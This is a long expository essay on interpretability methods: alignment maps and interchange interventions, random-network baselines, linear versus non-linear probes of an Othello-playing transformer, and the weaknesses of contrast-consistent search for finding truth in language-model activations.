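These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap, in which φ and its inverse cancel out and the network itself must produce the correct output. IIA is computed from runs with a swap, in which the map can send the activation to one that produces the required output. If the toy network always chose the wrong verb, we could use the same recipe with unused activations from the other side of one half.

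The map, rather than the network, most likely computes the algorithm. An untrained model still gives different texts different activations, so a map with enough capacity can recover the order of the names and then write an activation that triggers the right name. The copycat network posed the same difficulty, but interventions were supposed to rule out such cases. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps may partly "learn the task", because IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

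They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs, and they describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The maps they trained did work on new test examples, but IIA was low in a further experiment with names that had not appeared in training. This is a useful check, because a general method for finding the indirect object shouldn't depend on particular names. But low IIA on new names doesn't show that the algorithm is absent, because a map can also fail on them if it describes a real mechanism badly.

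The algorithms in these experiments use ordinary properties and relations, such as whether two objects are the same and who gave something to whom, rather than anything like "grue". A naturalness constraint on the algorithms' variables would therefore not have ruled out any of the results, but a constraint on the map φ, such as limiting it to rotations, could have. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem of fitting any algorithm to any network doesn't arise with linear maps.

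That limit could make researchers miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, but without it they can find almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and point out that the dispute over how complex a probe should be never settled the matter either. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia models, because the scores from those maps followed the models' real abilities, but say they can't justify this formally. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), reports that even linear maps can produce false positives.

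### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend a permissive definition of implementation. They define it relative to a class of permitted maps, and acknowledge that with no limit on the class, the maps that fit every algorithm to every network "look rather gerrymandered". But they think a causal explanation describes what would happen if things were different, and a researcher with a successful map can answer every such question about the network in the algorithm's terms. The researcher can also control the network perfectly in those terms, and change one variable without disturbing the others.

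They deny that every true claim about implementation explains much, and illustrate this with a second circuit for hierarchical equality. It computes L, as before, but its other intermediate variable is D, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects and then outputs. No component compares the right-hand pair alone. We can still recover R from L and D, because D records whether L and R are equal. The circuit therefore implements the first algorithm under a map that re-describes L and D as L and R.

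The edits this map requires are awkward. To set L to "yes" and leave R alone, a researcher has to fix L and also replace the rule for D so that D depends only on the right-hand pair. Many people would say that the second circuit doesn't really use the first algorithm. Geiger and colleagues take that intuition to be about what makes a good explanation.

They think a successful map is about all we would need if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or in a task whose limits nobody has specified. If a child who passes the test with shapes and faces has a general way of judging whether two things are the same, she should also pass with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. This prediction is only reasonable if arrows affect the same internal states as shapes and faces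 do. There is little reason to expect that if the map uses states unrelated to how the system works.

They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how language models behave on unusual versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers. The test with new names supports the same approach, since a map that had looked perfect failed when the inputs changed.

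Geiger and colleagues consider restricting maps by a "metaphysically weighty" notion of naturalness, or by an independent theory of what internal states represent. They say either restriction would need a justification beyond control and answers to what-if questions. They think the right limits depend on the system and the explanation's purpose. They would accept a preference for linear maps if these led to better predictions, but not on the grounds that linear relations are natural in themselves.

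Geiger and colleagues' treatment of mistakes shows why some preference of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm whose rule for R includes this exception fits the network exactly, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues agree that, strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with the exception. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the plain algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler and likely to be better for prediction, or because the larger system tends to correct such errors.

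A rule with a single built-in exception is much like "grue". Harding's third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation, therefore seems to need a preference for simple or natural rules, or a standard of correctness from outside the network. Researchers often have such a standard for the output because they know the right answer. For an intermediate variable such as R, they have one only if they have already decided what R is supposed to represent.

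*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) places more specific limits on the maps. It defines a network's representations partly through linear maps with a norm of at most 1, which can't stretch any vector. Such a limit would stop a map from magnifying tiny differences, such as those between the third-layer activations that were 0.0003 apart. The paper also notes that the alignment between a network and a simpler causal model still isn't necessarily unique.

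*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions even if we don't know where each variable is in the network. In the circuit that computes L and D, for example, no separate component holds R. Constructive abstraction specifies where each variable is by matching it to its own block of the network.

### Untrained networks as a control

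In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted a sentence's sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

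These two results may have different causes. If a researcher checks enough directions, some will correlate with the labels by chance, as happened with the salmon. A probe that works on new sentences is more likely to have found something real. The averaged activations probably still carry information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" are a good guide to a reviewer's opinion. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

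Méloux and colleagues list similar findings for other methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reported that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model, could still look plausible after the model's weights were randomized. Researchers often look for concepts inside language models with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large set. Heap and colleagues (2025) applied them to transformers with random weights and obtained features that seemed interpretable. This too might reflect patterns in the text that survive random processing, so it doesn't follow that the features of trained models are meaningless.

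Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as a standard comparison. The researcher keeps the network's design, replaces its weights with random ones, and applies the same method. A finding about the trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than what random networks produce. Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels instead of the network. When Méloux and colleagues applied their comparison to probing, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

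The control works well on the Pythia results. With the reversible network as the map, untrained models already have an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score is not evidence about the effect of training. The trained models with 31 and 70 million weights score lower than their untrained versions. With linear maps, IIA rises as the largest model learns the task, so that result passes the control. A researcher can reach these conclusions without deciding which maps are natural.

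However, Méloux and colleagues call beating the random baseline "a very low bar". Training changes a network in many ways, and any of them could make a result beat the baseline. For example, if a model learns to distinguish singular from plural words, a probe for another property that depends partly on grammatical number may also improve. The control would then show that training affected the probe's result, but not that the network uses the property.

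### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues think that the deeper problem is non-identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always lead to different distributions of data:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

Here, θ would be an explanation of the network, and the data would include the results of interventions. If two explanations predict the same data, more data cannot help us choose between them.

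An earlier paper by Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tried the two usual strategies, which are to find the part of a network that produces a behaviour and then interpret it, or to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a matching part. They report that both strategies led to several incompatible explanations, even for networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues add that Méloux's team matched several algorithms to one network, and one algorithm to different parts of the same network.

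Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be correct, though incomplete, if they describe different pathways in the network. A network can contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same output, so if a researcher disables one, another may take over and the behaviour may not change. Having two explanations is a more serious problem when they describe the same part of the network and contradict each other about what it computes.

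The two circuits for hierarchical equality show what could settle such a disagreement. They give the same answer for every input, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. A researcher who can overwrite the circuits' own components can easily tell them apart. In the second circuit, setting D to "yes" makes the output "yes" for all inputs, while in the first, setting R to "yes" leaves the output dependent on the left-hand pair. If any alignment map is allowed, however, each circuit also counts as an implementation of the other. Requiring natural variables wouldn't help, since L, R and D are all simple facts about which objects or relations are the same, and the circuits differ in which of these facts has its own component.

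## The Othello board, described by colour or by whose turn it is

The gruesome predicates so far were all invented to test an argument. Research on a small network that plays the board game Othello produced a less artificial example, in which the awkward predicate was the ordinary word "black".

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change discs far from the new one, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

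Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. They gave it no rules or board, only a separate symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

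They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe (%) | Non-linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. A rough calculation suggests they were mainly picking up which squares were full. This can be read from the list of moves, since a square is full once someone has played there. Averaged over a game, about 53% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised the full squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time, almost exactly the error rate for the untrained network.

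The non-linear probes could not recover the board from the untrained network either, but they made very few errors on the network trained on random games, so training had made the board easier to recover. To check whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated this at each later layer. They then counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them, judging legality by the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that can't arise in legal play, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. They concluded that the network used a representation of the board, and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

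### One neuron and a new set of labels

Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found the interventions convincing but suspected that the probes were too powerful. Nanda compared two games that differed only in their last move and looked for which parts of the network changed its predictions. One neuron in layer 5 stood out. It responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when those colours were swapped.

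Black plays the odd-numbered moves, unless someone has had to pass. So the neuron was responding to the same situation each time from the point of view of the player to move, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. In Nanda's notation, C0 is the next square along that diagonal, so playing there would trap the disc on D1. The neuron raised the network's score for playing C0.

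Nanda then trained one linear probe for colour on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. Both were nearly perfect, and each was nearly the negative of the other. The direction that indicated a black piece when Black was to play therefore indicated a white piece when White was to play.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed this up with larger tests on the same network. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player to move. With the old labels, linear probes never got above 75.0% accuracy at any layer, while non-linear probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%, and they were at least 90.9% accurate at every layer. (On an untrained network, a linear probe got at most 37%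 in these tests. That is below the 47% or so that comes from always answering "empty", so it is a weaker baseline than the one in the earlier paper.)

The interventions also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added that square's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 without an edit. For erasing a disc, the corresponding averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. They also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's. This is some evidence about how the network computes "mine" and "yours".

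### "Black" as a gruesome predicate

For a square with a disc on it, the two sets of labels are related as follows:

| Player to move | Disc | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine |
| Black | white | yours |
| White | black | yours |
| White | white | mine |

In terms of the relative labels, "black" means "mine if Black is to move, and yours if White is to move". This definition has the same form as that of "grue", except that it depends on whose turn it is instead of the date of discovery.

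A little algebra shows why it defeats a linear probe. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = m × s,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose a layer stores m and s but not their product. A linear probe for colour computes

score = w·m + v·s + b,

and the score has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. There are two kinds of case with a black disc, so the probe needs w + v + b > 0 and −w − v + b > 0. Adding these gives b > 0. The two kinds of case with a white disc require −w + v + b < 0 and w − v + b < 0, which add up to b < 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both.

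Colour equals m on odd-numbered moves, where s is 1, and −m on even-numbered moves. This is why Nanda's two probes worked separately and were near negatives of each other. A probe trained on all the moves gets contradictory examples, so on average it can do no better than recognise which squares are full and guess their colours. With 53% of squares full, that gives about 73.5% accuracy, close to the 75.0% that linear probes reached.

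A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units, because

max(0, m + s) + max(0, −m − s)

is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the original probes learned something like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that those probes computed the board themselves. If Nanda is right, they did compute something, but it was only the last step, from "mine" and "yours" to black and white. The network had already done the harder work of tracking which discs had changed hands.

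The translation also runs the other way. Since m = colour × s, "mine" means "black if Black is to move, and white if White is to move". Goodman made the same point about "grue" and "bleen", and the truth table doesn't show which pair of words is basic. If the network had stored colour and turn instead, linear probes would have succeeded for colour and failed for "mine". (If it had stored the product as well, both would have succeeded, as can happen in language models.)

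The rules of Othello do favour one pair. If we swap the colour of every disc and also swap whose turn it is, the same squares remain legal. Legal moves therefore depend only on which discs are mine and which are yours, whatever the player's colour. The toy network with four words had the same structure, with grammatical number in the place of "mine" and the mixed property (singular and feline, or plural and canine) in the place of colour.

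The interventions in the two papers could not show this, because each edit left the turn unchanged. With the turn fixed, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing its colour, so it isn't surprising that both methods gave almost the same number of errors. It would be more informative to change the turn, if a researcher could do so while leaving every "mine" and "yours" alone. The network's predictions should then stay the same, even though every disc would now count as the opposite colour.

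### What a rule based on human concepts would have chosen

If a naturalness constraint had admitted only decodings that use well-established human concepts, "black" and "white" would have been the obvious choice, since the rulebook uses these words and anyone can see which discs they apply to. They also do well on a more metaphysical standard such as Lewis's, because a disc keeps its colour until someone traps it, while a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next even if nobody has touched it. Li and colleagues started with colour, which led them to describe the representation as essentially non-linear. The preference for linear probes, a rule about decoders, led Nanda to a better description.

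This is a real but limited problem for a constraint based on human concepts. "My disc" is an ordinary idea that Othello players use all the time. A constraint that allowed any familiar concept would have allowed both descriptions, so it would not have ruled out the better one, but it would not have helped anyone choose between them either.

Requiring probes to be linear was also not enough to find the better description. Linear probes failed with colour labels, and the idea for the new labels came from a close look at one neuron. A researcher who accepted only linear probes and never thought of changing the labels might have concluded that the network had no representation of the board, which would have been a worse mistake than calling the representation non-linear.

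Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two objects is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. Suppose a network that calculates this force has a neuron whose value is r². We could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. They conclude that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder".

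That is right about the words, but the network's later computation can give a reason to prefer one description. If the next step divides by the neuron's value, squared distance is the better description of what the neuron contributes, because that step doesn't require the distance itself. The same reasoning favours "mine" over "black" for the part of the network that picks legal moves, though it would favour "black" in a network that had to output the number of black discs. So a description can be more or less natural relative to a particular later computation, much as Harding proposed when limiting probes to what the later layers could plausibly compute.

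### Labels chosen after the first ones failed

A sceptic could object that the first labels failed, so someone tried others until a linear probe worked. If we can always blame a linear probe's failure on the labels, no experiment could count against the linear representation hypothesis.

The worry is serious because a linear probe can read some labels perfectly whatever the network does. For example, we could pick any direction in activation space and call a board position "zorp" if its activation lies on the positive side. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that some property or other is linearly readable. Newman made a similar objection to Russell.

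Unlike "zorp", "mine" and "yours" are defined by the game, without reference to activations, and one short rule relabels all 64 squares on every move. Nanda got the idea from a neuron's behaviour before training any new probe, and the later tests used 1,000 held-out games, which contain millions of squares. Isaac asks for a reason to expect the match. Here the reason is that the network has to predict moves for both players, and relative labels let it use the same rules for both.

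Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted in advance that the original probe was doing some computation on top of an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation. Olah's prediction makes the result more impressive than an explanation found afterwards. However, as Nanda reports it, the prediction didn't specify which features would be linear, so if nobody had found any, its supporters could have kept looking. Nanda calls the result moderate evidence for the hypothesis, which seems fair. To know how much weight to give it, we would also need to know how often people have searched for better labels without finding them, and failed searches are rarely published.

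Researchers can avoid choosing labels at the start by using sparse autoencoders. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares them with linear probes on the Othello network. It finds that the probes mainly detect features useful for classification, while the autoencoders give a better view of how features combine. It decodes features related to a disc's colour and to its stability, a strategic notion that earlier work on the network had not examined. But an autoencoder's features come without names, so whoever interprets them must still choose between "black" and "mine".

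### A board or a collection of local rules

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research supports a two-step account, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. However, the neuron that Nanda studied seems to apply one rule to three squares, responding when C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's own. With enough such rules, a network could play legally without any step that deals with the whole board.

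Nanda and colleagues had already found that the two-step account was incomplete. From about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. This became more common near the end of the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move and a shortcut might be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

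Later work has not settled how much of the network's play depends on its representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board and represent it in similar ways, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But a collection of local rules could also determine the state of every square, so we can't tell from accurate decoding whether a network has a model of the board or only a collection of such rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) accepts that the Othello network has an internal model of the board, but points to evidence that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, and treats a model that fits only approximately as a partial explanation of behaviour.

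The training method also affects how much of the board a network represents. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, trained so that the processing at each move isn't rewarded for helping with later predictions. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic network. Perhaps an ordinary network keeps track of the board partly because this helps it predict later moves. However, the myopic network's training was less stable and it never predicted moves as well, so it may have represented less of the board just because it had learned less about the game.

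If the network does represent a board, a list of directions may be a poor description of it. A linear probe for the whole board uses 64 × 3 = 192 directions, and nothing in the list indicates that two of them concern the same square or that "mine" means the same thing on D1 as on E2. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, therefore built a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It converts the activation into a matrix B by a linear map and computes

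score for square s and label c = rₛᵀ B f_c.

The probe was about 99% accurate with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the 192 directions. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but so did edits based on the ordinary directions.

The saving in weights is smaller than it looks, because only the differences between a square's three scores affect a probe's answer. An ordinary linear probe therefore needs only two directions per square, or 65,536 weights. Lee and colleagues also found that the vectors for the squares form a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board are visible. But a probe can pick up some of the board's layout from its labels, even if the network has learned nothing, because neighbouring squares tend to fill up together in any game of Othello. Li and colleagues had already seen a jumbled version of the grid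 in probes trained on an untrained network.

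## Probes for truth, and for truth mixed with an arbitrary feature

The rules of Othello determine what is on every square, so researchers could always check a probe's answers. Nobody has a similar record of what a language model represents as true. A researcher can label statements as true or false, but the model may have learned a common misconception, or a fact that the researcher doesn't know. One well-known method was meant to work without labels, by searching for any feature with the logical properties of truth.

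### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They took yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts from each, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They ran both through a model and recorded the activations. To remove the obvious difference between the two, the last word, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

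They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. For each question, the probe's loss is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term penalises inconsistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence, and is zero only if the probe gives one of the two texts a probability of zero. Training minimises the average loss over all the questions. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

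Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was promising because CCS is meant to find the truth in a model's activations even when its output is false. Their explanation was that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

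### Every yes/no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss gives no reason to expect truth. Let h be any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question, and take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0.

The first term is zero because h minus itself is zero, and the second because either h or 1 − h is zero.

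Suppose there are only two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 81?", and let h be 1 if the question contains a digit. (A real dataset would mix questions with both answers, but two are enough for the algebra.)

| Text | Probability from a truth probe | Probability from a digit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? Yes | 1 | 1 |
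| Is 22 + 59 = 81? No | 0 | 0 |

Each probe's probabilities add up to 1 for both questions, and one probability in each pair is 0, so both probes have zero loss. Yet the digit probe gets one question wrong, and swapping its "Yes" and "No" makes it get the other wrong instead. For 100 questions, there are about 10³⁰ such features, all with zero loss, and only two of them are truth and its opposite.

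A real probe's outputs never reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probes that are less than certain. With a small correction to the loss, so that it treats high and low probabilities alike, we can reverse any CCS probe's answers to whichever questions we like without changing its loss. They point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. But then which probe we get depends on the type of probe, the model and the prompt, and nobody has shown that these make a probe for truth more likely.

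The first theorem closely resembles Newman's objection. Hänni, in a LessWrong post, compares CCS to Ramsification, a way of defining new scientific terms through the statements that use them. "Charge", for example, would mean whatever makes our sentences about charge true as often as possible. Hänni expects that some convoluted meaning will usually fit too, and suggests limiting the search to natural concepts. In practice, these would be the features a model has learned, since a model trained on a useful task should have learned useful distinctions. This explicit naturalness constraint takes its standard of "natural" from the network. Hänni acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to list a network's features, so researchers search a larger set, such as all directions in a layer, that will also include non-features.

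### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They used it with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. CCS did well with ordinary prompts, but when they added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. They trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights, and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

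In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion accurately and the real sentiment poorly. In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. Earlier examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion of the text being classified. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. A linear probe trained with the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answers.

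A naturalness constraint would not obviously have helped, because ending in a particular word and being someone's opinion are both ordinary properties. Hänni's version of the constraint would probably allow them too, since tracking what the people in a text believe helps a model predict the text. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency conditions would solve the problem, because a model can also represent a character's beliefs, and these can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They also acknowledge that their probes may not track Alice's opinion, since a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end.

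A feature's prominence seems to have mattered more than the consistency condition. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, ignores consistency. Yet when applied to the differences between paired activations, it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which attempts to repair CCS, identifies its unstated assumption that once CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

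### The XOR of two unrelated features

A CCS probe that detects "Banana" or "Shed" has to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of "Banana" and "positive", which is true when exactly one of them is present. This is because the probe sees one text at a time, and has to give a high probability to texts with "Shed" and "positive" and to texts with "Banana" and "negative", but a low one to the other two combinations. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate directions, as the case of colour in Othello showed, so the model must already represent the XOR in a form that a linear probe can read.

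Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested in an online discussion that this may be common in language models. Samuel Marks found the idea very implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but concluded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and statements such as "The city of Turin is not in Italy", half of which contained "not". Half of the statements started with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Marks then trained a linear probe on the activations at layer 14 to detect the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'". Goodman's "bleen" has the same truth table, if we consider only green and blue stones:

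| Starts with "Alice" (or: first observed before t) | Contains "not" (or: green) | XOR (or: bleen) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

"Grue" is the opposite of the last column, so reversing the signs of a linear probe's weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other. Marks chose the two features because their XOR has no obvious meaning or use.

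If a layer held only the two original features, a linear probe could get at most 75% of the XOR labels right, by detecting statements that contain "Alice" or "not", which is wrong only when both are present. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements. Testing on held-out statements is essential because a linear probe with 5,120 weights could memorise the roughly 2,400 training statements. Marks got similar results with randomly generated passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

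The effect doesn't always appear. One person who replied to the post tried a different model with product reviews, and got over 90% accuracy on each of the two features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another found that in a version of Pythia with 70 million weights, XOR accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. But one clear case is enough to show that linearity doesn't exclude gruesome predicates.

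Rejecting every XOR would not work either because, as one commenter noted, truth in CCS is itself an XOR, like the banana feature. A text is true if the right answer is yes and the text ends in "Yes", or if the right answer is no and the text ends in "No".

### Why a network might contain such features

A single neuron can make an XOR readable. Let a and b be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. As with the mixed property of cat and dog words, a linear probe can read their XOR once it has the product ab as well as a and b. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and −2, so that its value is n = max(0, a − 2b). This is 1 when only a is present and 0 otherwise. The XOR is then

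b − a + 2n,

which is a weighted sum. The weights 1 and −2 are not special. With different coefficients, the same trick works for any neuron of this type whose two weights have opposite signs, which is true of about half of all neurons with random weights.

In a real layer, a neuron also responds to many other features, which obscure the signal. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that averaging over enough neurons recovers it. If only a few features are present at once, a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the product of every pair linearly readable. To keep the error below ε, the width has to grow roughly as 1/ε². *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests that, more generally, a linear probe can read any logical combination of such features with some error.

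On this account, XORs would be a by-product of having many neurons, but Marks has some evidence against it. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but scored no more than 75% on the XOR. This result does not contradict the proof, which requires a wide layer and few active features, because a shuffled language model may not meet those conditions. Some other probes on the shuffled model scored below the 50% expected by chance, probably because of the way Marks split a small, balanced dataset. If more of the true statements about India end up in the training set, more of the false ones are left for testing. Marks later reran the probes on 10,000 generated texts as a check.

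Marks gives most weight to another explanation, that a trained model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the XOR, and that a probe can add up these weak signals. One commenter suggests that the features interfere with each other. If some attention heads carry both features, their attention is split when both are present, so the model represents each feature slightly differently depending on the other. Another possibility is that the model computes many combinations early because later layers might need them. Combining features with "not" is useful for understanding sentences, but combining "true" with "banana" has no obvious use. Marks did not test whether the model's later computation depends on any of these XORs.

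The XORs seem less prominent than the original features. "Not" was visible in the direction along which the activations Marks studied varied most, and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. A researcher could therefore use prominence as a rough measure of naturalness, which might help a probe trained with labels avoid XORs. But prominence does not necessarily favour truth, since the most prominent feature in Farquhar's experiments was the added word or Alice's opinion.

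### Truth and negation

XORs can also mislead a probe trained on correct labels. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let g equal t for statements without "not" and −t for statements with it. Suppose that a layer stores both, and that a researcher trains a probe only on statements without "not". If the probe gives t a weight of w₁ and g a weight of w₂, its score is

- (w₁ + w₂)t for statements without "not"
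- (w₁ − w₂)t for statements with "not".

t and g fit the training data equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit the emeralds examined so far equally well. If w₁ is larger than w₂, the probe will also work on negated statements. If the weights are equal, it will do no better than chance on them, and if w₂ is larger, it will get every one wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found failures like this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and an earlier probe trained with labels, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The model was LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work. Probes trained on statements without "not" failed on the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured this failure across the layers of a model. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability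 that they rank a true statement above a false one (0.5 is chance). Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, meaning that they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated facts.

Although we defined g by an arbitrary-looking condition, it also represents whether the statement would be true without the "not". For "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", t is 1 and g is −1. A simple interpretation of these results, which the experiments don't prove, is that an early layer registers that Oslo and Venezuela don't belong together before a later layer processes the "not". If so, g is the more natural description of what the early layer holds, and truth is "g, reversed if there is a 'not'". Both are ordinary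 concepts, so we can't choose between them on that basis, but testing the probe on negated statements shows which one it has found.

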